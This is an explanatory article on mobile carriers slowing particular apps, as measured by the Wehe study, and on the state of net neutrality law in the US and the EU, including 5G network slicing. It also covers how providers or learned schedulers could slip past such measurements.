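To separate deliberate limits from chance slowdowns, Li and colleagues then pooled the tests for each app and network. On the American carrier Sprint, for example, many of the original YouTube replays ran at about 2 or 10 megabits per second. The inverted copies also clustered at 10, but not at 2, so only the limit of 2 had to do with YouTube.

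The study covered just over a million tests by 126,249 users between January 2018 and January 2019. Of the 144 internet providers with enough tests, 30 in seven countries slowed at least one app. Most of these providers were mobile companies, and most of the slowed apps were video services. The most common speed limit was 1.5 megabits per second. Controlled tests with SIM cards from the four largest American carriers matched the users' results.

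The carriers did not treat competing video services alike. According to Fortune (2019), AT&T slowed Netflix in 70% of tests and YouTube in 74%, but never Amazon's Prime Video. T-Mobile had a different rule for almost every service, as Wehe (2018) found:

| Service | T-Mobile's treatment |
|---|---|
| Netflix, NBC Sports | Full speed for the first 7 megabytes, then slowed |
| Amazon Prime Video | Full speed for the first 6 megabytes, then slowed |
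| YouTube | Slowed from the start |
| Vimeo | Not slowed |

Seven megabytes is about 37 seconds of video at 1.5 megabits per second, so a Netflix film could start quickly with a sharp picture while a YouTube clip could not. Sprint also slowed tests of Skype, which competes with phone companies' own calls. Sprint denied singling out Skype, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the slowing on a plan they bought themselves, so the slowing may have affected only some plans.

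These results are old, and Sprint has since merged into T-Mobile. Users had run more than 2.5 million tests when Scientific American covered the project after a January 2025 court ruling. Measurement Lab, which hosts Wehe, publishes the data and a query that anyone can run to count the past week's suspicious tests by mobile carrier. The raw count doesn't separate real limits from bad connections, so judging what a carrier does today would require pooling tests as Li and colleagues did.

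### What the test misses

Wehe can detect that traffic was slowed, but not whether the user's mobile provider or another network between the phone and the server slowed it. *Localizing Traffic Differentiation* (Shmeis, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) extends Wehe by sending the replay from two servers at once, along routes that meet only inside the user's provider. If a single replay runs at 2 megabits per second and two simultaneous replays run at 1 each, the two are probably sharing one limit, which must lie where the routes meet. On four of five real mobile networks, the extension traced the slowing to the provider in more than 89% of tests. It doesn't work if the provider limits each connection separately.

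A provider could also evade Wehe. Shmeis and colleagues note that networks typically recognise an app by a website name that phones send unencrypted at the start of a connection. A network could instead identify Netflix by the address of its servers, and Wehe would miss this because its replays come from its own servers. Wehe also cannot detect a provider that lets its connection to Netflix become congested, since the replays may take a different route.

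### Why operators slow video

Operators argue that they must manage traffic because everyone near a mast shares the same radio capacity, and video uses much of it. Lower resolution may matter little on a phone screen. The plans that Li and colleagues bought for their controlled tests mentioned limits such as "video streaming at 480p", so some customers had accepted lower quality, perhaps for a lower price. Some video apps also chose a lower resolution than the carrier's limit allowed, so the limit had no effect in those cases.

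Operators also argue against treating all traffic alike because some of it tolerates delay better. A half-second delay disrupts a video call but goes unnoticed in a software update. An operator that isn't allowed to distinguish between them has to delay both or build enough capacity to avoid delaying either.

David Choffnes, who leads the Wehe project, accepts that an overloaded network might reasonably slow video. But he told Northeastern University that overloads are rare and brief, while the slowing happened everywhere and at all hours. Slowing traffic can also waste capacity. Li and colleagues found that phones on slowed connections needed up to 23% of the data resent because the network had discarded it to enforce the limit.

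Congestion may explain why a carrier sells a cheap plan with low-resolution video, but it doesn't explain why AT&T slowed YouTube and not Amazon. AT&T may not have meant to favour Amazon. The Wehe team points out that a network can't identify every video service, so a carrier that tried to slow all of them would still miss some and give those an advantage. Comcast's second system shows that an operator can avoid this problem by managing congestion according to how much data people use, whatever the app.

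### American law after January 2025

The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them with effect from June 2018 and restored them in April 2024. On 2 January 2025, before the restored rules had taken effect, a federal appeals court struck them down. According to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025), the court held that internet providers offer only an "information service", so the FCC has no power to impose such rules on them. The court ruled separately that the FCC can't regulate mobile broadband as a common carrier, a business that must serve everyone on equal terms. JSI's *Sixth Circuit Court Overturns FCC Net Neutrality Order* notes that earlier courts had deferred to the FCC's reading of the law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so new federal rules now probably depend on Congress.

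The earlier rules may not have achieved much. Every American mobile carrier that Wehe detected slowing apps after the repeal took effect had already been doing so before. The Wehe team concludes that carriers were ignoring the rules. But its data start in January 2018, a month after the FCC voted for the repeal, when carriers already had little reason to fear enforcement.

State net neutrality laws survived the ruling, and California's is the strongest. The federal government is now using broadband grants to stop states from enforcing them. NTIA, which runs a $42.45 billion programme to extend broadband, sets out in *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026) a clause that states must copy into every contract with a company that receives the money. In it, the state promises not to enforce net neutrality rules against that company or its affiliates anywhere in the state. A company that takes a grant to connect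 one rural valley would therefore be exempt in Los Angeles too. The clause's definition of net neutrality rules covers bans on blocking, slowing and paid priority, and the exemption would last 14 years in California, according to Dayen's *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (2026).

NTIA argues that such rules put the finances of the new networks at risk. *Trump admin demands states exempt ISPs from net neutrality and price laws* (Brodkin, 2025) reports that NTIA also treats net neutrality as a form of price regulation, which the law that created the programme doesn't allow.

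In November 2026 California accepted a $1.4 billion federal award to connect 270,000 people to broadband, but disputed the award's net neutrality condition in the same letter. The state's utilities regulator wrote that California's net neutrality law makes any waiver void, and that it would sign contracts with companies only after the dispute was resolved, according to Community Networks' *California Tells NTIA*. NTIA, the federal agency that administers the funding, replied that the award's terms are the whole agreement. Barbara van Schewick, a law professor at Stanford, thinks the letter preserves California's legal arguments but doesn't change those terms, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026).

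### The European rules and their proposed replacement

The EU's Open Internet Regulation of 2015 requires internet providers to treat traffic equally. They may manage categories of traffic, such as calls and downloads, differently if their technical needs objectively differ, but not for commercial reasons. They may slow particular apps only in limited cases, such as during exceptional or temporary congestion.

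Li and colleagues found no slowing by French mobile companies, despite many tests. They did find it at Telekom in Germany and at O2 and giffgaff in Britain, which was then still in the EU, so the regulation had not stopped it everywhere. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Telekom tariff that let customers stream video without using up their data allowance but reduced the video's speed.

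In January 2026 the European Commission proposed moving these rules into a new Digital Networks Act. Cullen International's *The DNA explained towards guidance on specialised services and reduced reporting obligations* (2026) describes the changes as limited. The digital rights group epicenter.works calls them a gutting of net neutrality, because the proposal drops 18 of the 19 recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation. Both descriptions can be accurate, because removing the recitals could change how the remaining text works in practice. epicenter.works' *DNA Quick Analysis* (2026) says courts and regulators have relied heavily on them to interpret the rules.

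The proposal would also let providers report less about how they manage their networks. This would save them paperwork, but Wehe can't detect most of what such reports could reveal.

When national governments discussed the text in March, they welcomed the decision to keep the core principles, according to a Council of the EU paper. In June, several objected to centralising power in Brussels and asked for more time (Szczepanski, 2026, *Digital Networks Act*). The 2015 regulation applies until a new law replaces it.

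### Paid 5G slices

A 5G operator can divide its network into slices, virtual networks that share the same masts but have their own guarantees of speed or delay. T-Mobile already sells slices to emergency services and businesses in the United States.

Suppose ten phones share a mast with a capacity of 100 megabits per second and get 10 each. The operator then sells two of them a slice that guarantees them a combined 30 megabits per second. Those two get 15 each, while the other eight share the remaining 70 and get 8.75 each. Wehe would find nothing wrong on any of those eight phones, because the original replay and the inverted copy would both travel outside the slice and run equally slowly. It could also miss a slice reserved for one video app, because its replays come from the Wehe app, not the video app.

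European law treats network slices differently depending on how operators use them. A slice that gives a customer faster access to the whole internet resembles any other premium plan. A slice for a particular service, such as remote control of machinery, can count as a specialised service. The operator may sell it if the service needs quality that ordinary access can't guarantee, and if the network has enough capacity to keep general internet access from getting worse. A slice that only made one company's videos load faster would be a paid fast lane.

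To apply the capacity test, a regulator would have to know that the eight customers would otherwise have had 10 megabits per second. They can measure the 8.75, but only the operator has the data to estimate the 10.

Under the Digital Networks Act, the Commission could issue binding rules on how operators may offer specialised services. Operators would then know for certain which network slices are legal. The EESC, a committee that advises the EU institutions, wants net neutrality to remain a central safeguard but recommends writing the exceptions with new 5G services in mind. epicenter.works would leave the decision to independent regulators. Its *Analysis of the IMCO Draft Opinion* (2026) warns that amendments in a European Parliament committee's leaked draft would create loopholes for paid fast lanes.

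In the United States, no federal net neutrality rule stops a mobile company from selling a video service a fast slice of its network. California's ban on paid priority could prevent such a sale, but it is among the rules that the state may not enforce under the grant condition.

### Learned controllers in mobile networks

Machine learning has a modest role in how mobile networks divide capacity. The clearest example is still the Ericsson neural network on T-Mobile's live network. Its predictions help the scheduler choose how fast to send data, but they aren't used to decide which phone gets priority. Equipment makers also sell software that learns when to switch off parts of a mast to save energy while keeping service above a set level.

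A scheduler that learned its whole allocation rule would be harder to check than one that follows the short formula for proportional fairness. If an operator trained it to maximise revenue, it might learn to slow video because video uses a lot of capacity and brings in no extra money. It could recognise video from the size and timing of the packets, without reading Netflix's name. Wehe's inverted copy has the same packet sizes and timing, so the scheduler would slow both replays and the test would find no difference.

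Li and colleagues suggest countering this kind of evasion by adding a second control that doesn't resemble any app's traffic. That still wouldn't catch a scheduler that favoured customers on expensive plans, because all the replays would come from the same phone. Testers would have to run the replays at the same time on phones with different plans, placed side by side.
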